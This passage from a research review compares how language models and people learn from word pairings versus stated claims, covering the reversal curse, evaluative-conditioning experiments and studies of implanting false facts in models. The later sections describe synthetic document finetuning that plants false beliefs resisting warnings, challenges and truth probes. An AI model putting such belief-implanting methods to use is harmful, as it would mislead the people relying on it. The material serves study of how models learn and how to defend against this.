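| Llama 3 8B | Referencing | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Narrative | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Referencing | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Narrative | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Referencing | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

The models trained on narrative text answered every simple question correctly but did badly when they had to use the facts in any other way. The larger Llama did no better at this than the smaller one. The scores in the multiple-choice column are weaker evidence than the two-step scores. Two of the three kinds of referencing text included multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the score is meaningless for a model trained on questions in that format. The two-step questions don't have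 this problem.

To find where the models stored what they had learned, Zhang and colleagues reset the finetuned layers one after another to their pre-finetuning values and checked which abilities disappeared. After narrative training, answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple choice depended on the lowest third, nearest the input. After referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. They conclude that a transformer stores co-occurrence and factual knowledge largely in different layers.

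They then used this to improve learning from narrative text. They reasoned that once memorised pairings have minimised the loss, no error remains from which the model can learn the relation. So they finetuned a model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and finetuned it again on the same text. The smaller Llama's score on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start raised it to just 40.5%, apparently because the model then learned the pairings in those layers. Where a model stores pairings and facts is evidently not fixed.

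The contrast between pairings and facts is also less sharp than the study's title suggests. The models trained on narrative text did better than guessing, which would give 25% on multiple choice and about 5% on the two-step questions, so they had learned something they could use, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The referencing texts didn't completely remove the pairing either. The researchers picked the wrong cities at random, so over several texts Copperton should still have appeared with Andoria more often than any other city did. But the texts made the pairing much less useful for prediction, which may have been enough to change what the models learned.

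All of these facts were neutral, and no text paired words in a way that conflicted with the relation it stated. If the result carries over to values, a model finetuned on plain statements that Orvane prevents fraud might complete "Orvane prevents" perfectly and still add "fraud" after "Orvane has nothing to do with".

### The reversal curse

Another well-known failure concerns the order in which a fact's parts appear. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, including that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They worded each fact in 30 ways. The name always came first in one group of facts, and the description always came first in another.

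When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, the model could describe the named person 50.0% of the time, but it never produced the right name from the description, or gave that name a higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than small ones, and adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help. Models can easily make the reversal, though, when the sentence is in the prompt.

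Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers call this evidence tentative, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and because OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

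They sketch an explanation based on the training loss. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'", the loss rewards it for predicting the film after the name, but not the name after the film. The update can therefore attach information about the film to the name without doing the reverse. Other training methods do better. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), the model GLM, whose training objective differs from plain next-word prediction, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

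After training on the statement that Barrington directed a film, a language model can fail to name Barrington when asked who directed it. This failure is called the reversal curse. Someone who believed the statement could answer the question, but so could a learner of simple pairings, because pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly two words are associated, is the same in both directions. The models acquired something more like a habit of continuing in one direction than a symmetrical link or a belief that they could use freely.

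The failure also does not prove that the model has no proposition at all. A person can know a fact and be unable to recall it from an unhelpful cue, and people generally find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as this one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always give a valid reversal, so a test can check for the wrong inference. The correct reversal of "Orvane prevents fraud" is "fraud is something Orvane prevents", and a model that inferred "fraud prevents Orvane" would have learned less about the relation than one that did not.

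The reversal curse could matter for values because text often evaluates something before naming it. For example, "The scam collapsed thanks to Orvane" trains a model to predict "Orvane" after text about a collapsed scam. If evaluations behave like names and descriptions, this training would do less to change what the model says when someone asks about Orvane. These studies tested only facts, so this is a guess.

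### What has changed in newer models

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was almost always right about the reversals when all the training sentences were in its prompt. After finetuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, because it favoured the names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description.

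Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception, in which the model did better than chance on reversals. They built a system of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense ones, and finetuned the model on short encyclopedia-like articles about the categories. They suggest that related facts helped with the reversals. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may get from eagles to birds by way of wings, "associatively if not logically". They offer a similar explanation for some success with syllogisms, since after "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" a model might continue "All X include Z" from associations alone. A correct inference is therefore weak evidence of a stored proposition when associations alone would produce the same answer.

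Finetuning worked much better when the researchers first put the training text in a model's prompt, had the model write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training set. The model could evidently work out what the text implied, but ordinary finetuning didn't make it do so.

Two studies from 2026 show that the reversal curse still affects more recent small models, and that researchers can get round it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights, still scored near 0% on reversals after ordinary next-word training. They then placed before each sentence a copy with some words blanked out, so that the model had to fill the gaps. Accuracy on the celebrity facts rose to 45%, but fell to 0% if they never blanked out the name the test asked for. The model apparently needed practice in producing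 that name from the rest of the sentence.

The improved model seemed to store a fact and its reversal separately. Its patterns of activity for the two were far apart, and a classifier that could detect only linear patterns could not distinguish a fact paired with its reversal from a pair of unrelated facts. A more complicated connection may exist. Still, a model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned as two separate facts what a person would have learned as one.

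In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a model to reverse facts without training it on the reversed versions. They finetuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. Along with forward facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the training set contained statements that are true of any couple, such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and statements that Bob's name is Bob. The model then answered about half of questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

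Before it learned this, the model picked up a shortcut. Within a few training steps it answered that Bob's wife is Bob, because in the added statements the name after "wife of" was also the answer. This habit faded as correct answers became more common, but never disappeared. The success rate also depended heavily on the names. It was close to 100% when each name was a single-token number, and about 10% when names were three tokens long. If the model had learned the general fact that husbands have wives, the length of the names should not make this much difference.

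## Do people's attitudes follow the pairing when the stated relation contradicts it?

The experiments with invented capitals and celebrities tested only neutral facts. Psychologists have studied what happens in people when a pairing and a stated relation support opposite values. Heycke and Gawronski give an everyday example in *Co-Occurrence and Relational Information in Evaluative Learning*. Several countries require pictures of disease on cigarette packets. If a health campaign printed pictures of skin cancer on sunscreen bottles, buyers would understand that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, but the pictures might still make them like the sunscreen less.

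In a typical experiment, people repeatedly see an unfamiliar item, such as an invented medicine, together with something good or bad, and learn how the two are related. The medicine may cause or prevent a health condition. In other versions the item starts or stops a sound, or is someone's friend or enemy. Using both good and bad things gives four kinds of item:

| The medicine | A learner of pairings concludes | A learner of claims concludes |
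|---|---|---|
| causes something good | good | good |
| prevents something good | good | bad |
| causes something bad | bad | bad |
| prevents something bad | bad | good |

When researchers ask people directly for their attitudes, the answers usually follow the stated relation rather than the pairing. Förderer and Unkelbach (2012), for example, showed people portraits of men who supposedly loved or loathed various animals. People preferred men who loved pleasant animals to men who loved unpleasant ones, and the preference reversed when the men loathed the animals. Results on indirect measures are much less consistent.

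### Creatures that stop a scream

In *The Effect of Object-Valence Relations on Automatic Evaluation*, Moran and Bar-Anan taught students about four families of cartoon aliens. One family started a relaxing melody, another stopped the melody, a third started a horrifying human scream, and the fourth stopped the scream. Aliens that started a sound appeared during its first two seconds and aliens that stopped a sound appeared during its last two, so both appeared with the sound for the same amount of time. Each sound played ten times. The students knew that the aliens were starting and stopping the sounds, and that a memory test would follow.

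There were 32 students in one experiment and 59 in the other. Their average ratings, from 1 (dislike strongly) to 9 (like strongly), were:

| Family | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started the melody | 7.63 | 7.54 |
| Stopped the melody | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Started the scream | 2.25 | 2.76 |
| Stopped the scream | 6.16 | 6.64 |

The students said they liked the creatures that stopped the scream more than those that stopped the melody, as propositional learning predicts. The indirect measures showed the opposite. On the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in Experiment 1, the students were faster when the creatures that stopped the melody shared a key with good words. The average score favoured these creatures by 0.21, almost the same as the 0.23 by which it favoured the creatures that started the melody over those that started the scream. A different sorting task in Experiment 2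 showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.11 and 0.12.

Forgetting doesn't explain this, because the students correctly identified what the families did about 95% of the time, and the results were the same among those who remembered all four roles. But the indirect measures were noisy, especially in Experiment 2, where different parts of the task agreed poorly with each other. Moran and Bar-Anan also warn that another measure, or a comparison between different families, might have detected an effect of the relation.

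These results seem to conflict with the study by Peters and Gawronski in which spontaneous reactions to strangers depended on which statements about them were true. Moran and Bar-Anan suggest that the findings could be reconciled if people form links from pairings they believe to be real, whatever the pairings imply. A creature that stopped the scream really did appear with it, whereas a stranger described in a false statement never did the thing described. "Orvane prevents fraud" might then link Orvane with something bad, while an accusation that readers immediately learn is false might not.

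### When people learn the relation

Hu, Gawronski and Balas (2017, Experiments 1 and 2) told participants how the items were related to the good and bad things before showing them the pairings. The participants' stated evaluations followed the relation, but their responses on an evaluative priming task followed the pairings. In this task, an item appears just before a clearly good or bad word, and the participant sorts the word as quickly as possible. People sort bad words faster after seeing something they dislike.

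In Experiment 3, participants saw the relation at the same time as each pairing. The word "causes" or "prevents" appeared between a medicine and a picture of a health condition. This time the relation reversed people's preferences on the indirect measure as well as the direct one.

The results may differ because people who learn the relation in advance have to remember it and apply it to every pairing, whereas people who see all three parts together can understand them as one event. Written text is usually more like Experiment 3, since "prevents" comes between "Orvane" and "fraud". But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Moran and Bar-Anan's students could also see what each creature did during the pairing, and their indirect scores still followed the pairing.

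Other studies have had mixed results. According to Heycke and Gawronski, some found that a contradictory relation weakened the effect of the pairing on indirect measures without reversing it, and a 2005 paper by Gawronski, Walther and Blank reported a full reversal in one experiment and no influence of the relation in the next. Both the APE model and propositional theories can account for these results, but only with assumptions added after the fact.

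Comparing a direct measure with an indirect one also can't show whether a difference between them arises when people learn or when they answer. To avoid this problem, Heycke and Gawronski looked for the effects of both the pairing and the stated relation in answers to the same question.

### Separating two influences on one answer

Heycke and Gawronski used the procedure from Hu and colleagues' third experiment. In their own first experiment, 95 people saw 12 invented medicines, each eight times, with a picture of good health (such as an elderly couple on bicycles) or bad health (such as tooth decay) and the word "causes" or "prevents". They then saw each medicine alone and had one second to say whether they would choose it.

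Heycke and Gawronski analysed the answers with a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the result of one of several possible processes and estimates how often each process occurs. Their model has three probabilities:

- R is the probability that the stated relation determines the answer.
- C is the probability that the co-occurrence determines the answer, if the relation doesn't. The person then answers "yes" to a medicine shown with something good and "no" to one shown with something bad.
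- B is the probability of guessing "yes" when neither determines the answer.

A person can answer "yes" to a medicine that causes something good for any of the three reasons. The relation favours it, the co-occurrence favours it, and a guess may happen to be "yes". For a medicine that prevents something good, the relation leads to "no", so only the other two can produce a "yes". The same reasoning gives all four probabilities:

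p(yes | causes good) = R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

p(yes | prevents good) = (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

p(yes | causes bad) = (1 − R)(1 − C)B

p(yes | prevents bad) = R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

Suppose that R = 0.5, C = 0.2 and B = 0.5. The relation determines half of the answers. The co-occurrence determines a fifth of the other half, or 0.1 of the total. The remaining 0.4 are guesses, and half of those are "yes", which adds 0.2 in every row:

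| Medicine | "Yes" from the relation | "Yes" from the co-occurrence | "Yes" from guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prevents good | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Causes bad | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prevents bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Researchers observe only the totals, but they can work backwards from them. The top two rows differ only in the contribution of the relation, and the middle two differ only in the contribution of the co-occurrence:

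R = p(yes | causes good) − p(yes | prevents good) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

(1 − R)C = p(yes | prevents good) − p(yes | causes bad) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so C = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

B = p(yes | causes bad) / [(1 − R)(1 − C)] = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

The model needs only three totals to find its three unknowns, so the fourth provides a check. R should also equal the difference between the bottom two rows, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. In real data the two estimates of R rarely agree exactly, so researchers choose the values of R, C and B that make the observed answers most likely, then test whether the remaining mismatch is larger than chance would produce.

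In Heycke and Gawronski's first experiment, people said "yes" to 61% of the medicines that caused something good and 48% of those that prevented something good, and to 40% of those that caused something bad and 57% of those that prevented something bad. The differences within each pair give two estimates of R, 0.13 and 0.17. The best-fitting values were R = 0.15, C = 0.08 and B = 0.52, and the mismatch was small. The relation determined about 15% of the answers, the co-occurrence determined about 7%, and people guessed the rest. Both influences were small but reliably above zero. Béna and colleagues list several other studies that found the same with this model or an equivalent one, and one that found only weak evidence for C.

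The size of C depends partly on an assumption about which influence takes priority. Heycke and Gawronski assume that the co-occurrence matters only when the relation doesn't determine the answer. If the co-occurrence took priority, the totals in the example would give C = 0.1 and R = 0.56 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. Both versions fit any set of answers equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Heycke and Gawronski repeated their analyses with the priority reversed and reached the same conclusions about what affected R and C.

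The model also assumes that the relation isn't good or bad in itself. This is reasonable for "causes" and "prevents", but Heycke and Gawronski warn that people prefer someone who likes others to someone who dislikes them, whoever the others are. That preference makes the two estimates of R differ, and it may be why the model fitted very badly when Béna and colleagues applied it to creatures that loved or loathed animals.

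### More time, more repetition and a two-day delay

A positive C could come from a link or from a belief that people only partly recall. Someone who learned that a medicine prevents a rash might remember only that it had something to do with a rash, and reject the medicine. Heycke and Gawronski ran five more experiments to test the two explanations, changing how people learned about the medicines or how they answered. The table leaves out a milder version of the viewing-time experiment, which found no reliable change in R or C.

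| What changed | Participants | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pairing lasted 1 second or 5 seconds | 390 | 0.12 or 0.17 | 0.10 or 0.11 |
| People saw each pairing 4 or 24 times | 187 | 0.19 or 0.27 | 0.09 or 0.14 |
| People had 0.75 or 2.5 seconds to answer | 386 | 0.10 or 0.29 | 0.06 or 0.15 |
| People answered at once or two days later | 195 | 0.17 or 0.13 | 0.11 or 0.08 |

All four changes in R were reliable and in the direction that both theories predict. People used the relation more when they had more time or more practice, and less after two days. Only the time people had to answer reliably changed C.

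Partial recall doesn't explain the results for C well. After two days, people should have forgotten "prevents" more often and relied more on the co-occurrence, but C didn't rise. The APE model explains this better because it allows a direct link to outlast a more complicated memory of the relation. It also correctly predicts that shorter viewing times reduce R without reducing C. However, repetition should strengthen links, and C was not reliably higher after 24 pairings than after 4. The estimate did rise from 0.09 to 0.14, so the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect a real increase.

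C more than doubled when people had more time to answer, which is a problem for both theories. If the pairing caused a quick reaction that people overruled after thinking about it, C should have shrunk. A smaller pilot study with 189 people showed a similar trend, but it was not reliable.

Perhaps 0.75 seconds was too short for people to recall much, so they guessed more and both R and C fell. Heycke and Gawronski consider this, but point out that people answered about as quickly in Hu and colleagues' priming task, where the pairing had a clear influence. At least in this experiment, the influence of the co-occurrence did not disappear once people had time to think.

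### Mixed feelings about the same item

The multinomial model treats each answer as following either the relation or the co-occurrence, so it can't show whether both influence one person at once. Béna and colleagues also point out that C may come partly from people who misread or forgot the relation. They therefore measured ambivalence, which means having both positive and negative feelings about the same thing. If the co-occurrence has its own influence, people should be more ambivalent about a medicine that prevents something than about one that causes it, even when they understand the relation correctly.

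To measure ambivalence, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how conflicted, undecided and mixed they felt about each item. Participants also classified each item as positive or negative by moving the mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two buttons in the top corners. The researchers measured how far each path departed from a straight line, because a person drawn to both answers should move in a more curved path.

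Experiment 1 used Heycke and Gawronski's medicines, with 223 participants. Experiment 2, with 217, used fewer medicines and showed the "causes" and "prevents" pairings in separate blocks. In Experiment 3, another 223 people learned about aliens that loved or loathed pleasant and unpleasant animals. The average ratings of ambivalence were:

| Item | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
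| Causes or loves something good | 3.98 | 2.85 | 2.49 |
| Prevents or loathes something good | 4.64 | 4.34 | 4.00 |
| Causes or loves something bad | 4.30 | 3.50 | 4.17 |
| Prevents or loathes something bad | 3.97 | 3.72 | 3.83 |

Ambivalence, averaged over good and bad things, was clearly higher for "prevents" and "loathes" in Experiments 2 and 3. In Experiment 1 the difference was very small, and it was reliable only when the researchers left out medicines that a participant had classified incorrectly. Béna and colleagues take these results to support an influence of co-occurrence beyond that of the stated relation.

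The support comes almost entirely from the items shown with good things. Preventing something bad did not make people reliably more ambivalent than causing it in any of the three experiments, and in Experiments 1 and 3 they were slightly less ambivalent. But preventing something bad is the case that matches the examples of sunscreen and of Orvane and fraud. People may also have felt uneasy about medicines that prevent good health because no one expects a medicine to do that, as Béna and colleagues note, rather than because of the pairing. They replaced the medicines with aliens in Experiment 3 partly to avoid this problem, but the ratings still didn't show the predicted difference for bad things.

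The mouse movements are somewhat better evidence. In Experiments 2 and 3, the paths curved more for "prevents" and "loathes", and the size of the difference did not reliably depend on whether the item had appeared with something good or bad. The differences were small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. In Experiment 2, the difference remained when the researchers looked only at medicines that participants had classified correctly, which makes it less likely that people had misunderstood the relation.

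In Experiment 4, participants read about the relations but never saw the pairings. They still reported more ambivalence when the relation and the valence of the US conflicted, but their mouse movements no longer showed it. So ratings of ambivalence can change without repeated pairings. The curved mouse paths may depend on seeing the pairings repeatedly, as they would if they came from links. But seeing the pairings repeatedly also gives people more practice with each item, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that links are responsible.

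### Can beliefs alone produce a positive C?

Bading (2021), in *Does association formation contribute to evaluative conditioning?*, argues that the multinomial method in its current form can't provide clear evidence of associative learning, because propositional learning could also explain the results. Heycke and Gawronski partly agree. They write that R measures how strongly the relation influences answers and C measures how strongly the co-occurrence does, but that either kind of learning could cause either influence. They intended to distinguish the theories by looking at what makes R and C larger or smaller.

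Even as a measure of influence, though, C can be misleading, because people who learn only claims may react less strongly to "prevents" than to "causes", as in the Orvane example. Suppose they say "yes" to 80% of the medicines that cause something good and 20% of those that cause something bad. They also prefer medicines that prevent something bad to those that prevent something good, but only by 60% to 40%. The equations then give:

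R = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

(1 − R)C = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so C = 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33

The model fits these answers perfectly, since the other estimate of R is also 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but the co-occurrence had no influence on the answers. The example resembles the results of Béna and colleagues' second experiment, where people classified the same four kinds of medicine as positive 82%, 20%, 57% and 40% of the time, and the model gave C = 0.38. One reason might be that "prevents" is harder to remember. Moran and Bar-Anan found a similar imbalance in students' ratings, which differed much more between creatures that started the two sounds than between creatures that stopped them.

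Weaker reactions to "prevents" or "stops" can make a preference smaller, but they can't reverse it. They therefore don't explain why Moran and Bar-Anan's students sorted faster when the creatures that stopped the melody shared a key with good words. Bading offers a different explanation for that result, which she calls similarity construction. People doing an IAT may look for anything the two categories on a key have in common, because this makes the sorting easier. Creatures that stopped a scream and words such as "pain" are both connected with something unpleasant. A student could notice this and sort faster without disliking the creatures or having formed an automatic link.

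A defender of C can reply that C and R behave differently, as they did when Heycke and Gawronski changed the viewing time and the delay. Béna and colleagues mention further support from Kukken and colleagues, who found that the two measures correlate differently with people's ratings. These findings suggest that C and R measure different things, but not that either one measures a link. As De Houwer's account allows, a person might hold two beliefs about the medicine, and the simpler one, that it often appears with a rash, might be easier to learn and slower to fade.

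Heycke and Gawronski left the possibility that people form two beliefs out of their predictions, because they thought it would make the propositional theory impossible to distinguish from a theory with two kinds of learning. So their results count against partial recall of a single belief, but they don't rule out two beliefs. De Houwer's proposed test, in which people learn that things shown together are usually opposites, would more directly distinguish two beliefs from a belief and an associative link.

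## Do models believe training text that is labelled false?

Suppose that someone finetunes a language model on thousands of articles about frauds committed by Orvane, and that every article opens with the warning "This document is false." The warning is a relational qualifier, like "it is false that" in a single sentence, but it applies to several hundred words that never mention it again. A model that ended up with a low opinion of Orvane might have learned only the pairing of Orvane with fraud. It might also have learned the claims in the articles and ignored the warning. Articles that credit Orvane with preventing fraud would separate these two cases:

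| What the model learns | Articles say Orvane commits fraud, labelled false | Articles say Orvane prevents fraud, labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings | Bad | Bad |
| Claims, without the warning | Bad | Good |
| Claims, with the warning | Little change | Little change |

The best evidence on such warnings comes from experiments with neutral facts.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model can come to hold a false fact. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all support a chosen claim. It has three steps:

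1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once.
3. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The loss is the same as in pretraining.

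They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
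| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

For comparison, the researchers also tried persuading the model through its prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude wrote. A third method, AlphaEdit, directly rewrites the weights that seem to store a particular fact.

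### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues count a model as believing a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally like other claims it treats as true.

One of the implanted facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped ambiguous answers. Synthetic documents and prompting both usually led to answers that fitted the false fact, except when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Models finetuned on paraphrases of a single text did about as well on direct questions as models finetuned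 on more varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the fact indirectly.

When challenged, the trained model kept repeating the false fact much more consistently than the prompted one. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. After this warning, the trained model still repeated the implanted claim that Kansas voters passed an amendment in 2022 removing protections for abortion rights, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. Most trained beliefs also survived four rounds of argument with another model. Egregious facts were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

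Thinking for longer made little difference. When Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, used up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it switched between the false fact and the true one in at most about 10% of cases. It may not have learned to question its own beliefs. Belief in the false fact fell substantially, though, when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a false account had a similar effect on the original model, so this may show only that models defer to whatever a search returns.

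A trained model might also be only pretending to believe what it had read. Slocum and colleagues tested this with situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model prompted to pretend that a false fact was true often stopped pretending. The trained models continued to treat the subtle false facts and the false accounts of earlier events as true much more often than the prompted model did.

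The researchers used truth probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. After the models' training, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the true one as false. Prompting had a similar effect. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama and trained probes to pick out the false ones. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events.

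A probe may flag a false fact because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text, rather than because the model disbelieves the fact. The facts that no probe flagged are also weaker evidence of successful training than they seem, because the original model already found many of the invented later events plausible.

### Warnings that the text is false

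Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every training document. The short version identified the text as a synthetic document meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

The warnings weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the other three classes. Yet when shown one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily spotted the warning and recognised the document as false. The original Llama also rated most of the documents without warnings as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Rewriting the material as conversations between a user and an assistant did not change the overall pattern, whether the warning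 came before the user's question or before the assistant's answer.

The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explained synthetic document finetuning, then used that method to implant false facts in it, as before. The model believed the false facts just as much as models without the extra training did.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. The training examples were conversations, each beginning with a system prompt that gave the false account, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers tested the model without the system prompt, it didn't believe any of the facts. This method resembles an inoculation prompt, which asks for an unwanted trait during training and is absent from the test. A similar instruction was less effective when placed at the top of ordinary documents. It still prevented belief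 in the egregious facts, but didn't completely prevent belief in the others.

### Why did pretending work when warnings didn't?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend causes training to change a part of the model that handles role-play, but not the part that answers truthfully. The model would then learn the false information as part of a persona. This explanation fits the results, but it is based on how the models answered after training, so other explanations are possible.

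Another possible explanation is that labelling a document false doesn't change the words the model is trained to predict in the rest of it. If an article opens with "This document is false" and then recommends baking cakes at 450°F, the model is still trained to predict that recommendation. It could learn that only labelled documents recommend this temperature, or it could change its view of cakes in general. Both reduce the loss, and if every document about cakes carries the label, nothing in the training data favours the first over the second.

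An instruction to pretend makes the false answers easier to predict from the start. A chatbot can already play along with a false premise, so it can give "450°F" a high probability without changing what it believes about cakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the token a probability of 0.05 after a warning and 0.9 after an instruction to pretend. The penalties are about 3.0 and 0.1, so training has much less error to correct in the second case. This explanation doesn't require a separate part of the network for role-play. The longer warning is harder to explain, because it also summarised the false account and so should have made the document more predictable. But a warning that a claim is false still gives the model less reason to expect the text to assert it than an instruction to assert it does.

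The format may also help explain why the instruction to pretend was weaker in ordinary documents. Developers train chatbots to treat a system prompt as an instruction about how to behave in the conversation that follows, but a line at the top of a web page has no such role.

None of these explanations directly explains why egregious facts are an exception. A likely reason is that the warning agrees with the model's existing knowledge. The model already has strong evidence against an inverse cube law, while the warning may be its only evidence against an invented event of 2025. Egregious beliefs were also the most fragile without any warning, so they were easier to dislodge.

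### Learning which label to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) found that a model can learn to take in more from text with one label than from text with another. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings and finetuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on two kinds of text. Definitions linked a string to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Questions and answers used only the string to give facts about the person, such as that xyz was a queen.

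Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

The researchers then asked new questions about the same strings. Compared with strings that had no definition, the model did better on strings with reliable definitions and slightly worse on strings with unreliable ones. So it had learned something from the unreliable definitions, even though they conflicted with the rest of its training data and could only make its answers worse. Krasheninnikov and colleagues thought the likely reason was "association by proximity", meaning that abc and Socrates had appeared side by side. That would be a co-occurrence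 effect, but a weak belief that abc is Socrates would cause the same mistakes.

In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings. All of these definitions were correct, but the training data had no questions that would confirm this, so the tag was the only sign of how reliable each definition was. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although the second-stage loss did not reward this difference. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from text with each tag, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

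The effect was small on questions about people's lives and larger when the researchers directly asked who a string stood for. It became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. On the direct questions, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the reversal curse.

One result doesn't fit the idea of learned trust. The researchers also defined some strings with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked what these strings stood for, the model did better than on strings defined with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined both stages of training into one. The first stage still clearly taught the model to learn less from the unreliable tag than from the reliable one.

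Perhaps the tags had come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried using these words as the tags, without the first stage of training. The model was better at naming the people behind strings defined with "is" than those defined with "is not", but it was no better at answering questions about them, such as which country they lived in. Even a plain negation only partly influenced what the model learned.

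The researchers also compared the training updates from definitions with those from the matching questions and answers. After the first stage, the two pointed more in the same direction when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning that definition should also have helped with the questions. A simple classifier couldn't tell from the model's activity which tag a string's definition had carried, so the model was probably not recalling the tag when it answered. The tag seems to have mattered mainly during training.

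### Why source credibility mattered in only one study

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by attributing the claims in their documents to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason.

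Both findings can be right if a model learns to use a label only when the label has helped it predict other text. In the study with random tags, using unreliable definitions led to wrong predictions about thousands of answers. In the study with synthetic documents, all 40,000 documents agreed whatever their source, so using the source would not have improved a model's predictions. In support of this explanation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that when each tag was right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between the tags and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers.

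This could also explain why the warnings failed. The finetuning data had no questions that the model would get wrong if it believed the labelled documents. A direct test would be to train a model on labelled documents together with questions whose correct answers contradict them, then train it on labelled documents about new facts. If the explanation is right, the warnings should begin to work on the new documents.

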